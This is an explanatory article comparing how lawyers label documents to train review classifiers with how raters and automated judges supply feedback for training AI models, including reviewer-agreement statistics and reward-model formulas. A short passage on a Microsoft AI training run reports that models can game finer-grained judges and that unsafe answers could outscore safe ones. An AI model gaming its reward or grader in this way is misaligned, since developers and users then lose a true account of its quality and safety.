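# Expert Labelling in Legal Document Review and Human Feedback in AI Training

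## How lawyers train document classifiers and how raters train AI models

In expert labelling, people with specialist knowledge judge examples so that a machine-learning system can learn to reproduce their judgments. In large lawsuits, lawyers read a sample of documents, mark the ones the other side has asked for, and use those marks to train a classifier, a program that sorts the remaining hundreds of thousands of documents. Companies that build AI models pay people to rate the models' answers, then train the models to give answers that such people would rate highly.

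In both legal document review and AI training, a fairly small number of human judgments determines a very large number of outcomes, and the people making those judgments sometimes disagree or make mistakes. Lawyers have had to defend their labelling before judges and opposing parties for more than a decade, and they have developed checks on it. Whether AI developers could use those checks depends first on how each kind of labelling works.

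### Discovery and the people who label

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The requesting party serves a written request for production, and the responding party must search its files for *responsive* documents, meaning those the request covers. It must hand over all of these except those that a legal privilege protects, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Grossman and Cormack, a lawyer and a computer scientist whose experiments supply much of the evidence on legal review, reserve "relevant" for anything pertinent to the dispute, though many practitioners use "relevant" and "responsive" interchangeably.

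Document requests tend to be broad. The organisers of a 2009 research exercise wrote a mock request for everything in the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, relating to fantasy football, gambling on football and related activities. An email proposing a bet is plainly responsive, but two careful lawyers could disagree on whether an email about a child's football practice is. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, by Cormack and Grossman, used this request in a 2014 simulation and put the number of responsive documents at 8,850 out of 723,537.

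The *subject-matter expert* (SME) is the lawyer whose understanding of the case the review team treats as authoritative on such calls. EDRM's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) give the role to a lead attorney who knows the claims and defences. Baksa (2019), in *The 2019 EDRM TAR Guidelines*, describes the typical SME as experienced and expensive, which is why SMEs seldom read everything themselves. *First-level reviewers*, who are contract or junior lawyers, do most of the reading under the SME's written instructions. They can ask the SME when they are unsure, and many teams log the SME's answers so that the next reviewer with the same question gets the same ruling. Even so, EDRM warns that a team of 15 reviewers may label less consistently than two lead attorneys.

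EDRM cites a 2012 RAND Corporation report in which document review accounted for 73% of discovery spending. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, still calls review the most expensive part of discovery.

### TAR 1.0: train first, then sort

*Technology-assisted review* (TAR) reduces how much people have to read. Software turns the text of each document into a list of features, such as which words it contains. People label some of the documents, an algorithm learns which features go with which label, and the resulting classifier scores every other document. A US federal magistrate judge first approved the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Vendors sell two main versions, TAR 1.0 and TAR 2.0, and Guruli presents both as current options in 2026 alongside newer generative AI tools.

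TAR 1.0 keeps training and review apart. EDRM illustrates it with a collection of 200,000 documents, 20,000 of them responsive. The work goes roughly like this:

1. A human reviewer labels a random *control set* of 400 to 2,000 documents. The labels give an estimate of how much of the collection is responsive (here 10%), and they later serve as a yardstick for the classifier.
2. The SME, or a small group that the SME has briefed, labels a first batch of training documents called the *seed set*. The team can find these by keyword search, draw them at random, or even write artificial ones from the wording of the request.
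3. The software fits a classifier and picks more documents for labelling, either at random or from among those whose scores are most uncertain. Training usually takes between 400 and 2,000 documents.
4. After each round the team compares the classifier's verdicts on the control set with the human labels. When the match stops improving, training stops.
5. The team freezes the classifier, ranks the whole collection and chooses a cut-off. To find 80% of the responsive documents, the cut-off has to sit low enough to catch 16,000 of the 20,000.
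6. Reviewers can then read the documents above the cut-off, to confirm that they are responsive and to look for privilege. As a rule nobody reads the documents below it.

A poorly trained classifier can still reach the 80% target with a lower cut-off, but people must then read more unresponsive documents. EDRM therefore treats the decision to stop training as a question more of cost than of whether the review is defensible. That reasoning holds only if the control set is labelled correctly, since the team has nothing else to measure against.

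### Continuous active learning: train while reviewing

*Continuous active learning* (CAL), also called TAR 2.0, has no separate training stage. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) published a version that needs only one responsive document to start, which can be invented. The software adds 100 random documents, provisionally labelled not responsive because nearly all of them will be, and fits a classifier to the whole set. It then drops the random documents and shows the reviewer the highest-scoring document in the collection. The reviewer labels it, it joins the training set, and the cycle repeats with 100 new random documents. Each batch shown to the reviewer is a tenth larger than the last, rounded up, so the first few contain one, two and three documents and later ones contain hundreds.

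Because the documents most likely to be responsive come first, reviewers see mostly responsive material early on and mostly non-responsive material towards the end. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, found that a simple stopping rule works well: review ends once the "not responsive" labels outnumber the "responsive" ones by more than 1,000. By then a person has read every document the team will count as responsive.

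This changes who trains the classifier. An SME can label 2,000 training documents, but in EDRM's example a CAL team aiming for 80% must label more than 16,000. Few clients would pay an SME to do that, so the first-level reviewers' ordinary decisions become the training data.

The published evidence on efficiency favours CAL. Cormack and Grossman simulated eight review tasks in 2014, four from the Enron exercise and four from real legal matters. In all eight, CAL found more of the responsive documents with less reading than a classifier trained on randomly chosen documents. A classifier trained on documents it was uncertain about could match CAL, but only if the team stopped training at exactly the right moment. These results call for some caution because Cormack and Grossman developed CAL and advocate it. EDRM declined to rank the two workflows and notes that CAL may require more reading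 when a large share of the collection is responsive.

### Human feedback for AI

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it which of many plausible answers people would want. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to teach it this, using judgments from *raters*, who may be crowd workers, contractors or specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists three jobs for crowd workers: choosing between outputs, evaluating safety, and trying to provoke bad behaviour.

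Collecting human feedback usually starts with a contract. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a developer and a data vendor agreeing on long, intricate instructions, much as an SME instructs first-level reviewers. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and provide weekly batches of data for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer can expect to throw away a larger share of the data from them.

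The rater sees a prompt with two answers and says which is better, often on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some developers have used eight-point scales, which rule out ties. For training, developers commonly reduce the response to a single bit, A or B, called the *preference label*. Raters can also score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5, but training more commonly uses comparisons.

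Raters who give preference labels compare two answers, so, as Lambert points out, the one they choose may be wrong as long as the other is worse. Lawyers instead label a document by whether it falls within the request, regardless of the other documents.

Training generates far more answers than raters could ever read. The developer therefore trains a *reward model*, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer and expresses it as a score. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the usual training data as pairwise preferences in the style of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

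P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all pairs. If 72 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead is ln(72/28), or about 0.94.

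The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't change any of them. The formula also doesn't include the rater's identity. A split of 72 to 28 becomes a moderate lead on one shared scale, whether it came from careless raters or from two groups of careful raters who want different things.

In the last step the AI model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the AI model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the typical objective, which is to maximise

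average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference version, normally the model as it was before this stage. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike any that raters judged. Developers also try to collect labels on their current models' outputs because, as Lambert explains, labels on other models' outputs are less useful. A lawsuit's documents, by contrast, mostly stay the same while lawyers label them. Direct preference optimisation, a family of methods, trains the AI model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

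### Rubrics and automated graders

Raters now share this work with machines. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria against which a grader marks an output. Shan and Shao express the simplest version as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w its weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about medication gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about interactions and 2 for plain language. An answer with the right dose in plain language, but without the warning, earns 7 out of 10. The grader may be another language model acting as an "AI judge", or, where the criterion allows it, a program that checks mechanically.

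Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes a training run that combined all of these. A reward model represented human preferences. AI judges scored behaviour that the team wanted to adjust quickly, without waiting for new human data. Programs checked instructions such as a limit of ten words. If the team had simply added the scores together, a well-written answer that broke the safety policy could still have outscored a safe one. In one audit, 87.8% of the responses that violated the policy had reward-model scores of 3 or more. The team therefore gave the minimum reward to any response that failed a safety judge, whatever its other merits. For style, Microsoft AI found that judges using a coarse scale of 0, 1 or 2 were harder for the model to game than judges using finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt.

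Experts are still scarce in this arrangement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) address subjects where experts can judge quality well but only for a small number of outputs, and they train against proxy rewards between those judgments. For the newest commercial models, the share of feedback that comes from humans is not public. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data as unknown and calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

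### Measuring a review, and measuring agreement

Legal review has four standard measures of how well a search went. Suppose the classifier marks 25,000 of EDRM's 200,000 documents as responsive, and 16,000 of those 25,000 are.

- *Richness* is the share of the collection that is responsive: 20,000 out of 200,000, or 10%.
- *Recall* is the share of the responsive documents that the review found: 16,000 out of 20,000, or 80%.
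- *Precision* is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are: 16,000 out of 25,000, or 64%.
- *Elusion* is the share of the discarded documents that are responsive: 4,000 out of 175,000, or 2.3%. An *elusion test* estimates it by labelling a random sample of the discards.

A low elusion figure does not necessarily mean high recall. In the eight matters that Cormack and Grossman simulated, richness ranged from 0.25% to 3.92%. At 0.25% richness, a team that discarded the whole collection unread would report an elusion of 0.25% and have a recall of zero. Lawyers cannot judge recall by intuition either. Cormack and Grossman describe a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found about 20%.

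These four measures require someone who knows which documents are responsive. When two people label the same documents and neither person's labels are treated as correct, reviewers' agreement can be measured instead. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 documents, each marks 100 as responsive, and 50 of those documents are marked by both.

| | B: responsive | B: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
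| **A: responsive** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **A: not responsive** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 900 of the 1,000 documents, a raw agreement of 90%, but 850 of those 900 are documents that neither marked responsive. *Overlap*, also called the Jaccard index, excludes those 850. It is the number of documents both reviewers marked responsive divided by the number that at least one marked responsive, which here is 50/150, or 0.33.

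*Kappa* keeps all the documents but subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each picked 100 documents at random would both mark a document "responsive" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not responsive" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

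Preference labels have no large set of easy negatives. If A and B each win half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and two raters who agree on 72% of pairs have a kappa of (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which is again 0.44. So 90% agreement between lawyers and 72% between raters can reflect the same consistency beyond chance, and raw percentages from the two fields are not comparable. Even with equal kappas, the raters disagree on 28 items in every hundred and the lawyers on 10, and training has to handle the disputed items either way. Overlap cannot be used for preference pairs because neither answer corresponds to the rare category.

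We can't tell from any of these figures which reviewer is right. Two reviewers who misread the request in the same way would have a kappa of 1. If we treat reviewer B as the authority in the example, A has 50% recall and 50% precision, and B gets the same scores if we treat A as the authority instead. This is why Grossman and Cormack call a recall figure "essentially meaningless" without an account of how it was estimated.

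### Three uses of a label

People use labels to train a system, decide what happens to a particular item, or measure how well the work went. The same labelling mistake has different consequences in each use.

A label used to train a classifier or a reward model is one of thousands, and its effect depends on the others. A label that decides what happens to an item takes effect directly. Grossman and Cormack observe that only one reviewer reads the vast majority of documents in a manual review, and that reviewer's decision alone determines what happens to them. A mistake can keep evidence from the other side or hand over a document nobody asked for. A mistake in a label used for measurement doesn't change which documents are handed over, but it makes the review look better or worse than it was.

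Legal workflows combine these uses of labels differently. In TAR 1.0, the control set is used for measurement and the SME's other labels for training, while the classifier's score determines what happens to most documents. In CAL, each label both trains the classifier and determines what happens to the labelled document. In their 2014 simulation, Cormack and Grossman kept training and measurement strictly separate. They trained the classifier on a first reviewer's fallible decisions but, for the real legal matters, measured its performance against the documents that had passed a second review and quality checks. In one matter, only about 31% of the documents the first reviewer had marked responsive met this stricter standard.

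AI developers use ratings mainly for training. A rater's choice between two answers normally doesn't decide what happens to either one, since both were written to be compared. Developers also use ratings for measurement. Microsoft AI, for example, tests its reward models on a held-back portion of its rating data and on annotators' ratings of outputs from the training run itself. If the people who label the test data share a bias with those who labelled the training data, the test will not detect that bias in the reward model. The same problem arises in document review when an SME labels both the training documents and the control set.

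Lawyers have had to deal with that difficulty while facing opponents who have every reason to object to a bad label. Do their checks on expert labels also work for the human feedback that trains AI?

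## How often lawyers agree on the same documents

People usually check one reviewer's labels by having a second reviewer label the same documents, so it matters how often two careful reviewers agree. Researchers who gave the same documents to two or more reviewers found much less agreement than implied by many lawyers' long-held assumption that manual review was close to perfect.

### The "practical upper bound" of 65%

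The best-known figure for agreement comes from search specialists, not lawyers, who judged news articles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an annual exercise called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in which research teams test search systems on a shared collection of documents. Someone first has to decide which documents are relevant to each search topic. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined how much the test results would change if someone else made those decisions.

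NIST used 14 assessors. For each of 49 topics, the topic's author and two other assessors independently judged the same documents, 13,435 in all. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, report overlaps of 42.1% and 49.4% between the topic's author and the other two assessors, and 42.6% between those two. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, reports kappas between 0.45 and 0.51.

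Voorhees concluded that 65% precision at 65% recall was a "practical upper bound" for search systems, because people agree at about that level. Suppose two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and have 65 in common. If one assessor's marks are treated as correct, the other has 65% recall and 65% precision. Their overlap is 65 of the 135 documents that at least one of them marked, or 48%.

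The 65% bound applies when one person's idea of relevance guides the search and a second person with a different idea grades the results. Cormack and Grossman (2017) point out in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that a system that has learned the grader's own idea of relevance can score higher, and that several TAR systems have beaten 65%. They add that when recall and precision are high, a score tends to measure how well the system reproduces the grader's mistakes.

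Disagreement does much less harm when the aim is to compare systems. Voorhees found that systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessors judged the documents. Webber gives the rank correlation as 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes a repeat of the study on a 2019 TREC collection, with two new annotators per topic. Agreement was again low and the ranking again stable. However, the best systems now score about as well as the human annotators, so researchers can no longer use the collection to tell those systems apart.

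A stable ranking is little help in a lawsuit, where the court wants to know how much of the evidence a party found. Chandar, Webber and Carterette note in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement* that this absolute figure depends heavily on who judges the documents.

### Verizon's documents, reviewed again

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes the first large test on a real legal matter. The test used documents that the telephone company Verizon had reviewed for the US Department of Justice when buying its rival MCI. The original review took 225 attorneys about four months and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each relabelled a random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original labels.

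| Reviews compared | Raw agreement | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and Team A | 75.6% | 16.3% | 0.16 |
| Original and Team B | 72.0% | 15.8% | 0.15 |
| Team A and Team B | 70.3% | 28.1% | 0.24 |

Teams A and B had the lowest raw agreement of the three pairs but the highest overlap and kappa. Both teams marked far more documents as responsive than the original reviewers had, which left fewer easy negatives to raise their raw agreement.

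The original reviewers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as responsive, while Team A marked 1,209 and Team B 1,438. If Team A had marked all 488, its overlap with the original review would still have been only 40% (488/1,209), so some of the disagreement came from Team A's looser standard. But Team A marked only 238 of the 488, so the two reviews also selected different documents.

Reviewers can disagree widely about which documents are responsive even when they mark similar numbers of them. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, compared five groups that had each reviewed the same 10,000 documents. Wang (2011) reports in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* that each group marked between 49% and 58% of the documents responsive. Agreement between the groups was still low, and no group's work was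 clearly the best.

Roitblat and colleagues then had Oot, a co-author and senior litigator at Verizon, rule on the 1,487 documents on which Teams A and B had disagreed. Like the teams, he did not see the original labels. He found only about a quarter of these documents responsive. This brought the number of responsive documents in the sample to 955, of which the original reviewers had marked 216. Those 216 were 17.6% of the 1,227 documents labelled responsive in either the original review or the final labels, an overlap barely higher than each team's own overlap with the original review.

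Grossman and Cormack used these counts to show how much a reviewer's score depends on the standard used to measure it. Against the settled labels, Team A had 77.1% recall and 60.9% precision. Against the documents Verizon had handed over, its labels had 48.8% recall and 19.7% precision. Neither standard is neutral. The settled labels include 580 documents that both teams had marked responsive and Oot never re-examined, which inflates the teams' scores. The original labels came from 225 attorneys, few of whom knew much about the business issues or the case strategy when they started.

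### One lawyer, two reviews

If reviewers disagree because they are different people, one person working alone should be more consistent. In *A Modest Contribution to the Science of Search* (2013), Losey, an employment lawyer with 33 years' experience of document review, compared his own labels from two searches of 699,082 Enron documents for material on employees who had lost their jobs involuntarily. The searches were seven months apart and took him about 52 hours each. He did not consult his first labels during the second search.

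He found 661 relevant documents the first time and 579 the second, with only 285 in common, an overlap of 30%. Most of the mismatch arose because he used a different search method each time and never individually read many of the documents that the other search had found, not because he changed his mind. Among documents he read both times, counting duplicates once, he marked 211 as relevant both times and changed his label on 63, an overlap of 77%. With duplicates included, the overlap was about 65%.

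Losey changed his label from relevant to irrelevant on 32 documents and from irrelevant to relevant on 31. He judged all 63 to be borderline and found no accidental errors, such as clicking the wrong button. However, he was assessing his own decisions, and he remembered some documents from the first search, though he estimated fewer than 100.

Losey took the result as a reason to use as few experts as possible, ideally one. It suggests that a single motivated expert is more consistent than a large team, but comparing his 77% with the 16% from the Verizon study overstates the difference. The Verizon reviewers differed from Losey in their knowledge of the case as well as in number, and they reviewed a different collection for a different request.

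### TREC 2009 and its Topic Authorities

None of these studies had a lawyer who both defined responsiveness in advance and settled disputes afterwards, as an SME does in a lawsuit. TREC's Legal Track, which tests search methods for discovery, added such a lawyer. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, is the official report on the track's fourth year, which produced the football request.

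The organisers gave research teams seven mock requests and 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. For each request, a senior lawyer volunteered as *Topic Authority*. This lawyer answered the teams' questions about what counted as responsive, wrote guidelines for the reviewers who would check the results, and had the final say on disputed labels.

After the teams submitted their results, first-pass reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Law students did most of this work for four requests, and lawyers from professional review firms did it for the other three. The organisers then showed the labels to the teams, which could appeal against any they thought wrong. The Topic Authority's ruling on an appeal was final, and any label that nobody appealed stood.

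*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports 2,976 appeals among 49,285 first-pass labels, or about 6%. The Topic Authorities upheld 89% of the appeals. The successful appeals were concentrated among the rare responsive documents. First-pass reviewers had marked 5,386 sampled documents as responsive, and the Topic Authorities reversed 1,552 of those labels, more than a quarter.

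For the request about shredding and other destruction of documents, the first-pass reviewers marked 105 sampled documents as responsive. On appeal, the Topic Authority removed 50 of these and added 169 others, for a total of 224. The first-pass reviewers had missed three-quarters of the documents on the corrected list. Under their original labels, a system that found those 169 documents would have been marked wrong on each one.

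Correcting labels could therefore greatly change a system's score without any change to the system. Roitblat and colleagues report that in the previous year's exercise, which followed the same design, appeals on one request raised the leading team's estimated recall by 47%, to 62.4%, with 81.0% precision. In 2009 the strongest entries came from H5, a legal search firm, and the University of Waterloo, where Cormack worked. Between them they handled five requests and averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision against the corrected labels.

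Grossman and Cormack then used the same labels to estimate how well the first-pass reviewers would have scored if they had read the whole collection.

| Request | First-pass reviewers | Reviewers' recall / precision | TAR team's recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Law students | 75.6% / 5.0% | 77.8% / 91.2% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% / 26.7% | 67.3% / 88.4% |
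| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% / 12.5% | 86.5% / 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 36.9% / 25.5% | 76.2% / 84.4% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% / 89.0% | 76.1% / 90.7% |
| **Average** | | **59.3% / 31.7%** | **76.7% / 84.7%** |

Reviewers can label most documents correctly and still have an average precision of 31.7% when richness, the share of documents that are responsive, is low. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are responsive. A reviewer who finds 590 of them and wrongly marks 1.3% of the other 99,000 as responsive will have a precision of about 31%, while labelling 98% of all the documents correctly.

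The averages of 59.3% and 31.7% may not be typical of manual review, because they cover only five requests and the results differ enormously between them. On the football request, the professional reviewers did about as well as the TAR team. The reviewers were also volunteers, and the comparison used their first-pass labels without correction, whereas a law firm would often check a sample and send some documents back.

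The reference labels also depended on appeals, and teams had no incentive to appeal a mistake that matched their own answer. Grossman and Cormack concede that a few errors went uncorrected, but argue that this made the manual reviewers look better than they were, because uncorrected labels counted as right. They also argue that the reviewers benefited from more detailed guidance. However, the reviewers worked from written guidelines, while the teams could question the Topic Authority directly, for up to ten hours in the 2008 exercise.

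The comparison with software needs extra caution because Grossman and Cormack chose the two of eleven teams that seemed most likely to show that TAR could beat manual review. One team was from Cormack's own university, and Grossman was the Topic Authority for the request on which the other, H5, competed. Their data support the claim that a good TAR process can outperform a single unchecked manual pass, but they don't show how an ordinary TAR process compares with a well-supervised review.

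### Error or difference of opinion

When a first-pass reviewer and a Topic Authority disagree, the reviewer may have overlooked something, or may have read the request differently. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 documents, from the requests on football and document destruction, that the professional reviewers had rejected but a TAR team and the Topic Authority had accepted. They sorted them into three groups:

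- 137 (65%) were *inarguable errors*, responsive on any reasonable reading. One email asked a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues.
- 67 (31%) were *interpretive errors*, which a reviewer could reasonably have rejected if the Topic Authority had not decided otherwise. In one, an employee wanted to leave work early for his stepson's football game.
- 7 (4%) were *arguable* even under the Topic Authority's guidelines. One teased a colleague about watching "manly Monday night Football".

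In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, they then extended the test to all seven requests and to mistakes in both directions. They judged the Topic Authority clearly right on nearly 90% of the overturned labels they sampled and clearly wrong on about 5%, with about 5% arguable. They write that they had expected to find mostly ambiguous documents, but they concluded that most disagreement is simple human error.

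Webber, Chandar and Carterette concluded instead that relevance is inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a post on Losey's blog. In their view, two reviewers can therefore disagree because they understand relevance differently, without either making a mistake.

Grossman and Cormack's method settles part of this dispute by definition. They asked whether a document was clearly responsive *under the Topic Authority's guidelines*, so a reviewer who had consistently understood the request differently would count as clearly wrong. They classed 67 of the missed documents in the first study, nearly a third, as interpretive errors, which were errors only because someone with authority had ruled on the point. They also examined only labels that the Topic Authority had overturned, leaving out failed appeals.

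Wang's experiment gives another reason to doubt that the errors were all simple slips. Four law students and four library-science students each labelled 100 documents for each of four TREC requests. For two of the requests, a Topic Authority had overturned the first-pass labels on half of the documents they labelled. The students agreed less about these documents than about the rest, which would be unexpected if the first reviewers had merely been tired or careless. On the request about financial forecasts, kappas between pairs of students ran from −0.02 to 0.47 on the overturned documents and from 0.26 to 0.77 on the others. Wang concludes that the original errors arose partly because the documents were harder to judge.

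Wang's result does not rule out error, because a hard document can still have a clear answer, for instance when one sentence in a long report is responsive. Legal training made little difference. Law students and other students both found 65% of the responsive documents, and the law students labelled 77% of all documents correctly, compared with 73% for the others.

Disagreement can also be predicted slightly from a document's text, which would not be possible if it came only from random slips. Chandar and colleagues studied Voorhees's documents, about 22% of which had not received a unanimous judgment from the three assessors. They expected more disagreement about documents that were hard to read, but found less. Assessors did disagree more about documents that moved between subjects, and many of the documents that seemed easy to read were transcripts of debates and interviews, which had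 short sentences but no single subject. The researchers then used their combined model to pick the ten documents per topic most likely to cause disagreement, but the assessors had disagreed about only a third or so of them.

Losey suggested in his post that human error explained the low agreement in Voorhees's study as well as in the legal ones. Voorhees replied in the comments that her assessors' differences were mostly not errors, because each had judged by their own idea of the topic and nobody's idea had priority. She did not dispute Grossman and Cormack's conclusion for cases where reviewers are trying to apply one lawyer's definition.

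Her distinction resolves much of the dispute, because a label can be wrong only relative to a standard, and TREC 2009 had an official standard while her own study had none. It is still unclear how many of the reviewers' errors were momentary lapses and how many came from a persistent misunderstanding of the Topic Authority's standard.

### What changes a label when the document stays the same

Labels also depend on what a reviewer has just been reading. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, showed assessors the same test documents mixed in with different sets of other documents. Assessors judged 54% of the test documents relevant when the other documents were chosen at random or because a classifier was uncertain about them. The figure fell to 42% when the other documents were those the classifier ranked most likely to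 be relevant. Borderline documents apparently seem more relevant when they appear among irrelevant ones.

In technology-assisted review (TAR), the mix of documents a reviewer sees depends on the workflow. In TAR 1.0, reviewers label a random control set, while continuous active learning shows them the highest-ranked documents first. A lawyer could therefore, without noticing, apply a looser standard to the documents used to measure a classifier than to those used to train it.

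Webber tested whether more detailed instructions help reviewers apply a standard consistently, using the TREC request about destroying documents. The reviewers were two final-year high-school students working as interns. They reviewed one batch with only the one-sentence request and another with the Topic Authority's five pages of criteria and examples. Each batch had about 234 documents, mostly ones that teams had appealed.

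The longer instructions made no significant difference. Kappa between the students was 0.52 with the short version and 0.53 with the long one. One student's agreement with the Topic Authority rose from 0.45 to 0.56, and the other's fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Webber designed the experiment to detect a change of about 0.23, so a smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. He also cautions that other topics or assessors might give a different result.

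The students then reviewed the documents again together. Their agreement with each other rose to at least 0.95, but their agreement with the Topic Authority ended between 0.67 and 0.69. The student who had started further from the Topic Authority improved, possibly just by adopting the other student's view. Two reviewers who discuss the documents can come to agree almost completely and still be wrong about what the lead lawyer wants.

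Some kinds of guidance may work better. All eight of Wang's students found the request about an accounting rule the easiest, and they credited a list of key terms in its guidelines. But the documents for that request included no overturned ones, which would have made it easier anyway. In an earlier study by Sormunen, cited by Webber, six master's students relabelled 2,772 TREC documents over six months, with trial rounds, corrections and regular meetings. Their kappa was 0.69, well above the figures for Voorhees's assessors, who worked separately.

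### Authority and accuracy

In a lawsuit, a senior lawyer has the right to decide what reviewers should look for. That lawyer certifies the production to the court, so Webber treats a reviewer's disagreement with the lawyer as the reviewer's error. If the lawyer decides, as the Topic Authority did in 2009, that an automatic warning about a full mailbox is responsive to a request about deleting documents, reviewers must follow that decision even if they think it is silly.

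A lead lawyer's authority over the labels covers only one side of the case. Voorhees wrote to Losey that even if a party labelled every document perfectly by its lead lawyer's standard, the other side would probably still dispute some of the labels.

An SME who has the right to set a standard may still misapply it when labelling thousands of documents. Cormack reviewed a sample of the rulings Grossman had made as Topic Authority and picked out ten that he thought arguable or wrong. Grossman then labelled those ten again without seeing her earlier answers. Grossman and Cormack report that she clearly repeated five of her rulings, reversed three and called the other two arguable. These were the ten most doubtful documents in the sample, so little can be inferred from them about her overall error rate. A Virginia state archivist who relabelled 2,798 emails from a former governor's administration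 for Cormack and Grossman also contradicted his own earlier labels on 901 of them.

Cormack and Grossman therefore propose treating any human label, including an expert's, as evidence about a document. They assume that each document really is relevant or not, but that people can observe this only indirectly. In their notation, a positive label means

Pr(relevant | labelled relevant) > Pr(relevant)

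The conventional approach sets the left-hand side to 1. In the alternative version, a second label from the same expert is useful because it can reveal a mistake in the first.

An expert may reverse a label because she misapplied her own standard the first time, perhaps by missing a sentence. She can then correct that one label. She may also reverse a label because she has changed her standard, as Losey believed he had done with his 63 documents. In that case, she may need to recheck every earlier label that relied on the old standard, including those nobody has questioned.

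## How often human raters agree on AI outputs

People who judge AI outputs disagree roughly as often as people who review legal documents. Their kappas range from about 0.3 to almost 1. A group's level of agreement seems to depend more on what its members judge and how precisely a good answer is defined than on how expert they are.

### Contractors and crowd workers, 2019 to 2022

In early work on human feedback, raters and researchers often preferred different outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a researcher and a hired labeller chose the same best output from several options 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Random choices among several outputs would match less than half the time, so these rates can still be better than chance. But the labellers preferred summaries that copied text from the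 post, and they liked the trained model's summaries, which the researchers found rather poor.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this by training their labellers to match the researchers' own judgments of which summaries were good. Each labeller compared two short summaries of a Reddit post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. To calculate agreement, the researchers ignored the degree of confidence and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so random choices would match half the time.

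Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (kappa 0.54), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (kappa 0.46). The margins of error are wide enough that researchers could in fact agree with one another more often than labellers agree with them. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time (kappa 0.44). A majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while a single labeller agreed with them 72% of the time on the same comparisons.

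Agreement also depended heavily on which summaries people were comparing. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, so kappa within this project ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. They set the standard themselves, so they had no outside standard to meet, unlike the students in Webber's document-review experiment.

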